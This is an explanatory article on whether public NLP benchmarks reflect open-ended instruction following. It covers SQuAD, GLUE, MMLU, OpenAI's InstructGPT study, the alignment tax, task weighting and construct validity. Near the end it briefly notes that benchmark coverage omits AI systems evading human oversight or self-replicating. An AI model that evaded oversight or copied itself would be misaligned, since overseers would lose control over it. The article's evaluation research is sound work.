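# How well public NLP benchmarks represent open-ended instruction following

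## Benchmarks, open-ended instructions and the meaning of "representative"

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers quote the scores when they release a model. According to *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a study of how researchers design these tests, benchmarks supply much of the public evidence for comparing models and judging claims of progress.

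Most of the best-known public benchmarks use closed tasks, which have one or a few correct answers that a program can check. But many of the instructions people give an assistant are open-ended, meaning that many different answers could satisfy them. For example, people ask it to draft a letter, explain a contract or make a paragraph less pompous. A high score on closed tasks is not obviously good evidence of skill with open-ended ones. This matters because developers also use benchmark scores to decide which training methods to keep.

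### One question and one letter

Two examples show the difference. The first comes from MMLU, a widely used test that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. One of its mathematics questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and the options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The correct answer is B, because the list includes both 25 and 100. In the original procedure, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. B earns one point, and any other letter earns none. Random guessing scores about 25% on the test.

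Scores on single items then have to become one number. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks the process into three steps: select the items, score each one, and aggregate the results. In the ordinary case the tester uses every item, each score s is either 0 or 1, and the aggregate is the mean:

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

A model that gets 730 of 1,000 items right has an accuracy of 73%. Producing that score involves a choice at every step.

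The request "Draft a letter to my landlord about the broken heating" has no single correct answer. A good letter might be firm or conciliatory, and four sentences or a page long, depending on how the tenant gets on with the landlord, how long the heating has been off, and the local law. Two excellent letters might have hardly a sentence in common, so a program that compares a model's letter with a stored one will mostly measure similarity rather than quality.

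Open-ended instructions still have requirements. The tenant's letter is bad if it cites a nonexistent statute or doesn't mention the heating. A program can even check some requirements, such as a 200-word limit, but a letter can meet all of the checkable ones and still be useless to the tenant. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built several openly released models, makes the same point with poems in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). He prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different assistant, and asks the reader which is better. Readers can't settle that question by looking up a fact, as they could if asked who is president of the United States.

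### How public NLP datasets came about

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to the 1960s, when buyers ran standard programs on competing computers to decide which to purchase. In the 1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, a research agency of the US military, helped bring a similar idea to speech recognition and machine translation. In what became known as the Common Task Framework, competing teams used the same public training data for the same task, and a referee scored their systems. Researchers could then test ideas every hour instead of getting results twice a year.

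This arrangement is very good at showing which of two methods does a fixed job better, but it doesn't help researchers choose the job. That hardly mattered in the early cases, because the job met a need from outside research, such as transcription or translation.

Later datasets were less closely tied to anyone's needs. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released *SQuAD*, a reading test with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it, and highlighted each answer in the text. For example, the answer to a question about what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". Rajpurkar and colleagues required each answer to be a segment of the passage partly because such answers are "easier to evaluate than free-form answers". The workers were therefore looking at the answers when they wrote the questions, whereas people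 who ask an assistant a question usually do not know the answer.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, combined nine existing datasets into one test of general skill with English. The tasks include deciding whether a film review is positive, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Eight of the nine tasks require a category as the answer and the ninth requires a number, so none requires a written reply. The public leaderboard ranked models by the unweighted average of their task scores.

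By July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE appeared, the best system scored 88.4 on it, against an estimated 87.1 for people without special training. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) designed a harder replacement, *SuperGLUE*, on the same principles, which they wrote down this time. They chose eight tasks, most of them from about 30 proposals. They required every task to have an automatic score that agrees well with human judgement, and noted that some text-generation tasks don't meet this condition. They weighted the eight tasks equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for weighting them differently.

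MMLU followed in 2020, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice papers for medical licensing and graduate admission exams. Hendrycks and colleagues knew of proposals to test models on the text they write, but said that generated text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and built a test that was simple to score.

These decisions were sensible for comparing research systems. Automatic scoring is cheap, and two laboratories that run the same test the same way should get the same result. But the tests left out open-ended writing because no program could mark it, and nobody had first shown that people did not need it. Raji and colleagues describe the tasks in supposedly general benchmarks as "samples of convenience", put together from whatever the designers had to hand. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*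 (2026) similarly hypothesizes that technical "paths of least resistance" and the available data often drive the design of newer tests. There were exceptions, such as BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task that uses yes/no questions people had typed into Google for their own reasons.

### What general assistants changed

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Lambert explains that a model asked for the capital of France may carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if filling in a quiz. Turning the model into an assistant takes further training, and four terms for that training recur in the literature.

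Instruction tuning means training a model on tasks phrased as instructions so that it learns to follow prompts. The underlying technique is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer supplies example prompts with good answers and trains the model to make such answers more probable. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjusts the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred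 answer relative to the rejected one. "Preference training" covers both methods.

Preference training lets a developer improve the letters a model writes without defining a correct letter, as long as people can tell which of two letters they prefer. Testing can work the same way. An evaluator gives two models the same prompts, asks a judge to choose between their answers, and reports the win rate, which is the share of comparisons that one model wins. Suppose models A and B each answer 200 prompts, and the judge prefers A on 110, prefers B on 70 and calls 20 a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is (110 + 10) / 200, or 60%. If ties count as losses, it is 55%. A win rate depends on the opponent, the judge and the prompts, so a model can have a high win rate with poor answers if its opponent's are worse.

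Public datasets changed more slowly than the models. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), a founding work on instruction tuning, used 62 existing public datasets, with ten instruction templates for each. A sentiment dataset, for example, became a series of requests to say whether a review was positive. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) covered 1,616 tasks of 76 types, but its contributors were NLP practitioners and students, who drew on existing datasets, by-products of earlier data collection, and synthetic puzzles such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each item came with a list of acceptable outputs, and a formula scored the model's answer by its overlap with them.

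"Instruction following" had come to mean either performing a research task from a written description or doing what a user wants. OpenAI had reason to care about the difference because it had paying customers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that public NLP datasets did not reflect how those customers used its models.

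Lambert describes a shift from early chat tests judged by a language model to broad suites covering knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, and then to a focus on hard reasoning and the use of software tools. Tests of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, are the latest addition. Developers now also use closed tasks to train models, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers.

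### Representative of what?

A benchmark can only be representative of a particular target, such as the messages people send to a consumer chatbot in a given month or the questions that reach a housing charity. The same test might closely match the charity's questions but have little in common with the chatbot's messages. Some research tasks have no such target. One part of GLUE is a diagnostic set in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Wang and colleagues write that this task has "no natural input distribution", meaning that there is no stock of real requests from which to draw a fair sample.

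Once there is a target, a benchmark can fail to represent it by testing the wrong types of task. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations between users and assistants. The benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while the users wanted broader, more practical knowledge and structured explanations. However, the conversations are mostly in English and come from people who agreed to share them, and these people may not be typical.

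A benchmark can also have the right types of task but unrealistic inputs. A test item about the landlord would probably state the fault, the dates and the remedy the tenant wants. An actual tenant might type "heating broken 2 weeks landlord ignoring me what do i say", and mention three messages later that the rent is overdue. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests that require software tools, with users who were ambiguous or uncooperative, or who changed their minds. Nearly all the models did noticeably worse as the users became less ideal, which is evidence that tidy inputs make a model look better than it is. No model succeeded on more than 40% of the test overall, but that figure is weaker evidence because it also reflects how hard the tasks were.

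Even with the right tasks and realistic inputs, the scoring rule may reward something other than what users want. The position paper *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating an easily computed score as a measure of some complex quality without evidence that it measures that quality (construct validity). Its examples include legal citations that read fluently but point to no valid authority. A rule that rewards fluency would pass these citations even though a client would reject them.

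Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the others. If a designer collects a thousand real requests from tenants but scores each answer by its word overlap with a stored reference letter, the tasks and inputs are right, but the scores may still be worthless.

A test can predict performance on a task it does not resemble. The written part of a driving test looks nothing like driving, yet people who fail it may well be worse drivers. Similarly, if the models that do best on multiple-choice questions also write the best letters, an unrepresentative benchmark could still rank models correctly. Evidence that benchmarks differ from real use therefore does not by itself show that they mislead. However, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) states that there is "no general way to prove" that a concrete benchmark faithfully measures an abstract task.

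### What each kind of evidence can settle

Different questions require different kinds of evidence. Records of real conversations show what people ask for and how they phrase it, but not whether the answers helped them. Comparing these records with inventories of what benchmarks contain can show that a benchmark has the wrong task types or unrealistic inputs. To detect a bad scoring rule, researchers need to have people grade answers that a formula or a model judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) has also graded, then check how often the grades agree.

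Other evidence helps show whether the differences matter. Simple arithmetic shows how much a test's mix of tasks can affect which model ranks first. Tests built from real requests show whether the rankings actually change. Training experiments scored on more than one benchmark show whether a developer would choose a different method depending on the test. Comparing scores across many models shows whether results on very different benchmarks rise and fall together. If they do, a closed test may be an adequate substitute for an open-ended one. Only studies of people using a model can show whether it helps them, which for the tenant means whether the landlord repairs the heating.

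## The InstructGPT experiment of 2022

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained some copies of GPT-3, the company's 175-billion-parameter language model, on public NLP datasets and others on answers and judgements from hired workers. When the workers compared the copies' replies to customers' prompts, they usually preferred those from the copies trained on workers' data. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that public NLP datasets "are not reflective of how our language models are used".

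The experiment used public datasets for training, but the same datasets often serve as benchmarks too. If training on them helps little with customers' requests, a high score on them may also be weak evidence of skill with those requests, but that is a separate inference. A second set of results, the models' scores on public benchmarks, addresses it more directly.

### The two public collections

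One collection was FLAN, 62 datasets that Wei and colleagues had rephrased as instructions and sorted into 12 groups, including sentiment, reading comprehension, translation and summarization. The instructions were typically one sentence long. When a task had a fixed set of answers, the prompt listed them for the model to choose from. FLAN also included some free writing, because up to three of the ten templates for each dataset reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one as positive or negative.

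Sanh, Webson and colleagues built the other collection to train a model called T0, which they describe in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They invited researchers to write varied and creative templates, and 36 people from 24 institutions took part. In one template, a Quora administrator asks whether to merge two questions, which sounds like a real request but still has only two possible answers. Sanh and colleagues left out datasets that were not in English, involved programming languages or required specialist knowledge such as biomedicine.

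OpenAI used the largest version, T0++, which has 55 training datasets. Of these, 33 are for question answering, five are for summarization, and two are for turning structured data into text. Most of the other 15 involve choosing a category or an option, such as the topic of a news article.

Models trained on each collection had done well on NLP benchmarks, so they were strong baselines for OpenAI's method. Wei and colleagues' model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it had not been trained on, despite being about 16 times smaller.

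### How OpenAI trained and judged the models

OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, which let other companies' software send prompts to a model. Most of the prompts in the experiment came from the Playground, a web page where API customers could try the models by hand. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, kept at most about 200 prompts per customer, and did not split any customer's prompts between the training data and the test data. They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers.

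All the models started from the 175B GPT-3. The SFT model was GPT-3 fine-tuned on good answers that labelers wrote to about 13,000 prompts.

InstructGPT added RLHF. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to give each answer a score r that predicts the rankings:

probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

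If response A scores one point higher than response B, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 73%. The language model was then trained on about 31,000 customer prompts.

OpenAI made the FLAN and T0 models by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. T0++ has 96 million examples, so the T0 model was trained on only a small sample of them. Ouyang and colleagues saved versions of each model during training and kept the one whose answers to customers' prompts got the highest reward-model score. This favoured the public-data models because it selected the versions most likely to please the labelers. FLAN's score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more training would probably not have helped it.

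The test set had 3,196 prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Labelers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ranked the answers to the same prompt. Their instructions were to favor helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues then calculated how often each model's answer beat the SFT model's.

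### What customers asked for and which answers won

Labelers also sorted customers' prompts into ten use cases. The examples below paraphrase ones that the researchers invented to resemble real prompts.

| Use case | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open QA | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ways to regain enthusiasm for a career |
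| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade pupil |
| Classification | 3.5% | Identify the language of some computer code |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up "cowboy" on Google |
| Closed QA | 2.6% | State the moral of the story supplied |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the course titles in a table |

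InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against the SFT model, while FLAN won 29.8% and T0 won 26.8%, each with a margin of error of two percentage points. In direct comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to FLAN 78% of the time and to T0 79% of the time, each with a margin of four points.

Ouyang and colleagues describe FLAN and T0 as "slightly worse" than the SFT model, although each had a win rate below 30% against it. The description and the win rates are consistent if the SFT answers were usually a little better, since a slightly better answer still wins the comparison.

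Training on public datasets improved performance on customers' prompts, but by less than training on the labelers' data did. Labelers rated FLAN and T0 above plain GPT-3, and about level with GPT-3 when it had a good prefix, a block of text before the prompt that gets the model to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had held a contest to find that prefix, spending an hour each. Training on more than half a million examples therefore helped about as much as a couple of hours of prompt writing. Ouyang and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the datasets are "not sufficiently diverse to improve performance" on customers' prompts.

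Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for InstructGPT's lead. The first is that public datasets favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The second is that it is hard to build public datasets that cover the variety of inputs real users care about. The use-case table supports the first reason, but they did not measure variety in the public datasets or the customers' prompts, so the second is more of a conjecture.

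The 18% figure depends on how one draws the categories. Two-thirds of it is open QA, which consists of questions without a source text. Some of these have a short correct answer, like the one about the Statue of Liberty, but others don't, such as "Who was the best human who ever lived?", one of the paper's examples of a prompt for GPT-3. Even closed QA, in which the user supplies the source text, includes questions about the moral of a story. So 18% probably overstates the share of prompts with checkable answers. But public collections also contain summarization and some extraction, and adding those two categories brings the total to about 25%. By any of these counts, most of the prompts asked for something public collections rarely contain.

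### How far the result supports the claim

InstructGPT's lead over FLAN and T0 is a poor test of the datasets because InstructGPT had both different data and an extra kind of training, RLHF, which a developer could also have applied to the FLAN model. The SFT model is a fairer comparison because it learned by imitating example answers, as FLAN and T0 did. Labelers preferred its answers to those of FLAN and T0 about 70% of the time, or somewhat less if some comparisons were ties. It was trained on about 13,000 prompts, while the chosen FLAN and T0 versions were trained on roughly 900,000 examples. This is good evidence that the labelers' data suited the customers' requests better than the FLAN and T0 datasets did.

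It is less clear why that data was better. Customers wrote only 1,430 of the SFT model's 12,725 training prompts, so training on customers' own prompts may not be the main reason. Labelers wrote the rest, some to match uses that people had described when applying for access to the API.

The training answers also differed. Those in FLAN and T0 are often a single word or phrase, and a model trained to give short answers may write a poor story even if it interprets the request correctly. The labelers' answers came from the same team that later judged the models, so the SFT model may have learned to write in ways that its judges liked. The datasets therefore differed in their tasks, prompt wording and answer style, and any of these could account for part of the gap.

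InstructGPT had a further advantage because all the prompts in its final stage of training came from the Playground, as the test prompts did. Training on these prompts is reasonable for a company that wants to serve Playground customers, but models generally do better on prompts like the ones they trained on. A test made of NLP datasets would have given FLAN and T0 the same kind of advantage.

Customers had written the test prompts for an early InstructGPT model, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these set up a pattern for the model to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that stops after the second. The results were much the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The researchers also brought in new labelers who had produced none of the training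 data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. Neither check included FLAN or T0, so neither shows whether the gap between models trained on the labelers' data and models trained on the public data would hold with different prompts or judges.

The labelers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted without seeing how the customer would use the answer. They marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. Two labelers from the original team agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time. The win rates therefore reflect the preferences of careful outsiders, and the customers might have chosen differently.

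Finally, the customers were unusual. For most of the project, people had to join a waitlist to use the API, and the list had started with OpenAI employees and so leaned towards their contacts. More than 96% of the prompts were in English. The data excluded production use, meaning prompts sent by customers' finished products, and the cap on prompts per customer reduced the weight of heavy users. The use-case table thus describes what a few early customers tried on a test page, and much larger records of use have appeared since. As the word "our" in their claim indicates, Ouyang and colleagues showed a mismatch only with their own customers' prompts, and they acknowledge that these customers do not represent all users of language models.

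These weaknesses limit how precisely the percentages apply elsewhere, but they probably don't overturn the basic finding. Generation and brainstorming made up more than half of the customers' prompts, while 33 of the 55 datasets in T0++ are for question answering. The sample would have to be very skewed for that difference to disappear.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues also scored their models on public NLP datasets, where the ranking often reversed. The table shows results for the 175B models without worked examples in the prompt. F1 and BLEU measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and higher scores are better in every row.

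| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0: questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: questions that require reasoning over a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag: choosing how a text continues (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

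RLHF lowered the model's scores by about 21 points on SQuAD and 15 on translation, even though labelers strongly preferred its answers to GPT-3's. A developer who looked only at these four tests would have thought that RLHF made the model worse. This result is more direct evidence about benchmarks than the FLAN and T0 comparison, because here the public datasets are used as tests, and the model that scores higher on them is not the one labelers preferred.

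Other public tests did not show the same drop. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from a passage, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 70.4% with RLHF, although RTE has only 277 items. A developer's judgment of RLHF could therefore depend on which public datasets they used for testing.

Some of the fall in SQuAD and DROP scores may come from wordier answers. In one DROP item, the stored answer to a question about age groups is "25 to 44". A model that gives this range in a full sentence gets a lower F1 score than one that gives only the range, because the extra words count against it. Users might not mind the full sentence. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how much of the loss came from wordier answers and how much from weaker reading.

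*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses on other tasks people may care about when it is trained to behave as people want. The paper warns that a high tax could encourage developers to use models that are more capable but less aligned.

To reduce the tax, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF stage. The model then trained to maximize the average value of

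r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + γ log π(z)

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's answer, and r is the reward model's score for that answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gives it. The second term therefore penalizes drifting from the SFT model. These two terms make up ordinary RLHF.

The added third term rewards the model for assigning high probability to z, a piece of the original training text. Each update therefore pushes the model towards both giving answers that labelers like and keeping its ability to predict ordinary text. The constants β and γ set the strength of the last two terms, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 and 27.8. In their paper, "InstructGPT" means this version unless they say otherwise.

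As the last column of the table shows, the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, and SQuAD and translation recovered most of their losses, but DROP hardly moved. Scores recovered more when the prompt included worked examples, with SQuAD matching GPT-3 at about 70 and DROP reaching 33.3 against GPT-3's 35.3. Labelers liked the answers about as much as before, so most of the benchmark losses could be avoided without giving up the gains from RLHF.

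A stronger drift penalty did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2.0 on a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

Ouyang and colleagues still saw value in public datasets. They wrote that the tasks in them are also instructions a language model should be able to carry out, and that the broadest instruction-following model would be trained on both kinds of data.

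## How the mix of tasks in a test decides its result

In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, RLHF lowered a model's score on SQuAD and raised it on RTE, so whether an average of the two went up or down would have depended on how much each test counted. Every benchmark that combines different kinds of task has this property, because its score is a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … = Σ w_t s_t

Here s_t is the model's average score on task type t, and w_t is the weight of that type. The weights add up to 1. When a tester averages over the items, each type's weight is its share of the items. A designer who collects 670 multiple-choice questions and 330 writing prompts has set the weights at 0.67 and 0.33, perhaps without meaning to.

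### How a ranking reverses

Suppose model X scores 80 on closed tasks and 50 on open-ended ones, while model Y scores 70 and 65. Their overall scores depend on the mix:

| Share of closed tasks | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 70.1 | 68.4 | X |
| 60% | 68.0 | 68.0 | Tie |
| 18% | 55.4 | 65.9 | Y |

If w is the share of closed tasks, X leads by 10w − 15(1 − w) points, or 25w − 15. The lead is zero at w = 0.6, and X trails below that. The mix in the last row is close to that of the InstructGPT customers' prompts.

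Changing the mix of tasks can reverse the ranking of two models only if each model is better at some of the tasks. If X also led on open-ended tasks, it would lead at every mix. How often reversals happen therefore depends on how much real models differ in their strengths. Models that score higher on one test often score higher on others too, which makes reversals less common.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tested how benchmark weights affect the ranking on a real leaderboard that averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 models. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights. The top model changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models reached first place. With weights close to equal, the top model still changed 12% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark among the six.

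When Sha and Zhao removed one benchmark, the leader fell to fourth, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. They also found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did. This fits an older result by Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, that swapping tasks can change which method looks best. A program can check the answers to all six benchmarks on the leaderboard, so the experiment doesn't show how the ranking would change if open-ended writing were added to the average.

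Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, derived a limit on how much a mismatch between a benchmark and its target can distort a comparison of two models. They sorted items by difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than by task type. Let L be the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes along the scale, and let W be the average distance the benchmark's items would have to move to match the target's spread of difficulty. Then the lead on the benchmark differs from the lead on the target by at most L × W. If L is 50 points and W is 0.1, the limit is 5 points, so a lead of more than 5 points on the benchmark can't become a deficit on the target.

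Sun and colleagues compared 25 popular benchmarks with an even spread of difficulty, their default when the target is unknown. Ten were at a distance (W) of at least 0.1 from it. These distances show that benchmarks implicitly weight some levels of difficulty much more heavily than others. Those weights could still be right for some purpose, since real requests may be mostly easy.

The weighted average also assumes that a point means the same thing on every task. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposes ranking models by voting rules instead, notes that averaging treats all the task metrics as homogeneous. Closed scores are usually percentages of correct answers, while open-ended scores might be a grader's marks out of 100. Suppose a stricter grader halves the open-ended scores in the example, to 25 for X and 32.5 for Y. The models then tie when closed tasks make up about 43% of the test instead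 of 60%, and X wins an evenly split test that Y would have won before.

Voting rules avoid adding scores in different units, but they also have drawbacks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes work by Zhang and Hardt, who used Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems, to analyse multi-task benchmarks. They found a trade-off between how diverse the tasks are and how stable the overall ranking is.

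### Reweighting a test, and what it costs

If a benchmark has the wrong mix, an evaluator can keep the items and change how much each one counts. To change the mix from 67% closed and 33% open-ended to 18% and 82%, the evaluator weights each closed item by 0.18/0.67, or about 0.27, and each open-ended item by 0.82/0.33, or about 2.48. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) calls results adjusted this way "deployment-weighted scores". The evaluator needs separate scores for closed and open-ended items, and preferably a score for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of item-level data makes validity problems worse.

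The price is precision, because most of the result now rests on a minority of the items. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, where aᵢ is the weight of item i:

n_eff = (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²

For 1,000 items, the weights above give an effective sample size of 1,000² / (670 × 0.27² + 330 × 2.48²), or about 480, so the reweighted test is about as precise as one with 480 items collected in the right proportions. For a model that gets around 60% of items right, the margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 4.4. This calculation assumes that scores vary about equally within the two types. If only 50 of the 1,000 items were open-ended, the effective sample size would be about 74, and the evaluator would do better to write more open-ended items. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which uses similar weights to predict scores on one benchmark from results on another,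 also recommends adding new material when the weights vary widely.

Reweighting cannot correct for a task type that has no items in the test. An evaluator who drops the missing type and rescales the remaining weights implicitly assumes that the model does as well on it as on the others. Suppose a model averages 70 out of 100 on the types that make up 90% of requests, and the test has no items for the other 10%. Its score across all requests could be anywhere from 63 to 73.

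Sun and colleagues proved that if a benchmark has no items in some range of difficulty, a model can improve throughout that range without any test on the benchmark's items reliably detecting it, however many times the evaluator repeats the test. Some gaps are serious. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the European Union AI Act's taxonomy of model capabilities. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods, and none concerned evading human oversight or self-replication.

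The other way reweighting can fail is harder to spot. The method assumes that a model scores the same on the test's open-ended items as on users' open-ended requests. That would be wrong if the items were all poems and the users wanted letters, or if the items were tidier than the users' messages. In the example, suppose Y scores 65 on the test's open-ended items but only 50 on real requests, while X scores 50 on both. At 18% closed, Y's true average is 53.6 and X's is 55.4. Even with exactly the right weights, the reweighted test puts Y more than ten points ahead of X, when Y is actually 1.8 points behind.

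### What should a test represent?

So far the target mix has been taken as known, but someone has to choose it. In an invented example, a service has 100 users. Each week, ninety of them send 10 open-ended requests each, and the other ten, who are programmers, send 210 closed coding questions each. A good answer to an open-ended request is worth $5, and a bad one costs $2. A good answer to a coding question is worth $1, but a bad one costs $10 because faulty code breaks things.

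| Target | Share of weight on closed tasks | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Messages: every message counts equally | 70% | X by 2.5 points |
| Users: every person counts equally | 10% | Y by 12.5 points |
| Economic value: messages count by what a good answer is worth | 32% | Y by 7 points |
| Costliest failures: messages count by what a bad answer costs | 92% | X by 8 points |

Every row has the same models, users and requests. The company that runs the service might care most about messages, since each one costs money to answer. A public body that wants to serve everyone would have more reason to count people. Ouyang and colleagues moved partway from counting messages towards counting users by capping the number of prompts per customer.

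Even when a test is weighted to match the messages people send, the weights depend on whose messages are used. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) sorted conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, by occupation and gave the greatest weight to the arts. A similar index from Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave the greatest weight to computer science. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* points out that records of use also reflect what people think a product can do. A test that copies today's messages therefore gives little weight to tasks that people have given up asking for.

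*GDPval* (2025) selects occupations by economic value. It covers the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each sector that contributes more than 5% of US GDP. The resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. By this standard, much existing testing focuses on the wrong work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market and found a concentration on programming that matched neither employment nor pay. But selecting tasks by economic value gives no weight to unpaid ones, such as writing to one's own landlord. *JobBench* (2026) selects the work that experts most want to hand over, instead of using economic value as the guide.

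Changing the weights of the tasks is not enough when some failures are serious. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed in 2012 that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or higher. A model can have a high average score and still fail on the mushrooms. A minimum score on each dangerous type of task is probably more useful than any average.

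The correct target for a benchmark depends on the decision it will inform. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) borrows a rule from clinical trials, in which researchers define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they choose a method. For benchmarks, that would mean stating the target before collecting items.

### The construct-validity argument

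The weighted average requires a list of task types. A designer could write one for a housing charity, but it isn't clear how anyone could for "language understanding" or "general ability". This is a question of construct validity, an idea that *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. They wrote in 1955 that a test needs this kind of validation whenever people interpret it as a measure of a quality they can't measure directly.

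*The Benchmark Trap* also describes a 2025 framework that separates a loose background concept, a precise version of it, the test, and the resulting scores. For the tenant's letter, the background concept might be helpfulness, and a precise version might be that the letter states the fault, gets the law right and asks for a definite remedy. The test would be a set of prompts with a rubric. A designer who chooses prompts without first defining helpfulness precisely has no way to tell whether they are the right ones.

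Raji and colleagues argue that if GLUE and SuperGLUE measured general language understanding, their tasks would follow from some theory of what understanding involves. Instead, GLUE's designers filtered their colleagues' proposals largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. The resulting test had little on negation and nothing on pragmatics, which is how people work out what a speaker means from context. It also mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. Nevertheless, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE in 2021, the company wrote that this "marks an important milestone toward general AI".

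The title of Raji and colleagues' paper comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. They write that the solution "is not to add more rooms". In terms of the formula, adding task types to a "general" benchmark doesn't help, because there is no complete list of tasks and so no right set of weights. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions.

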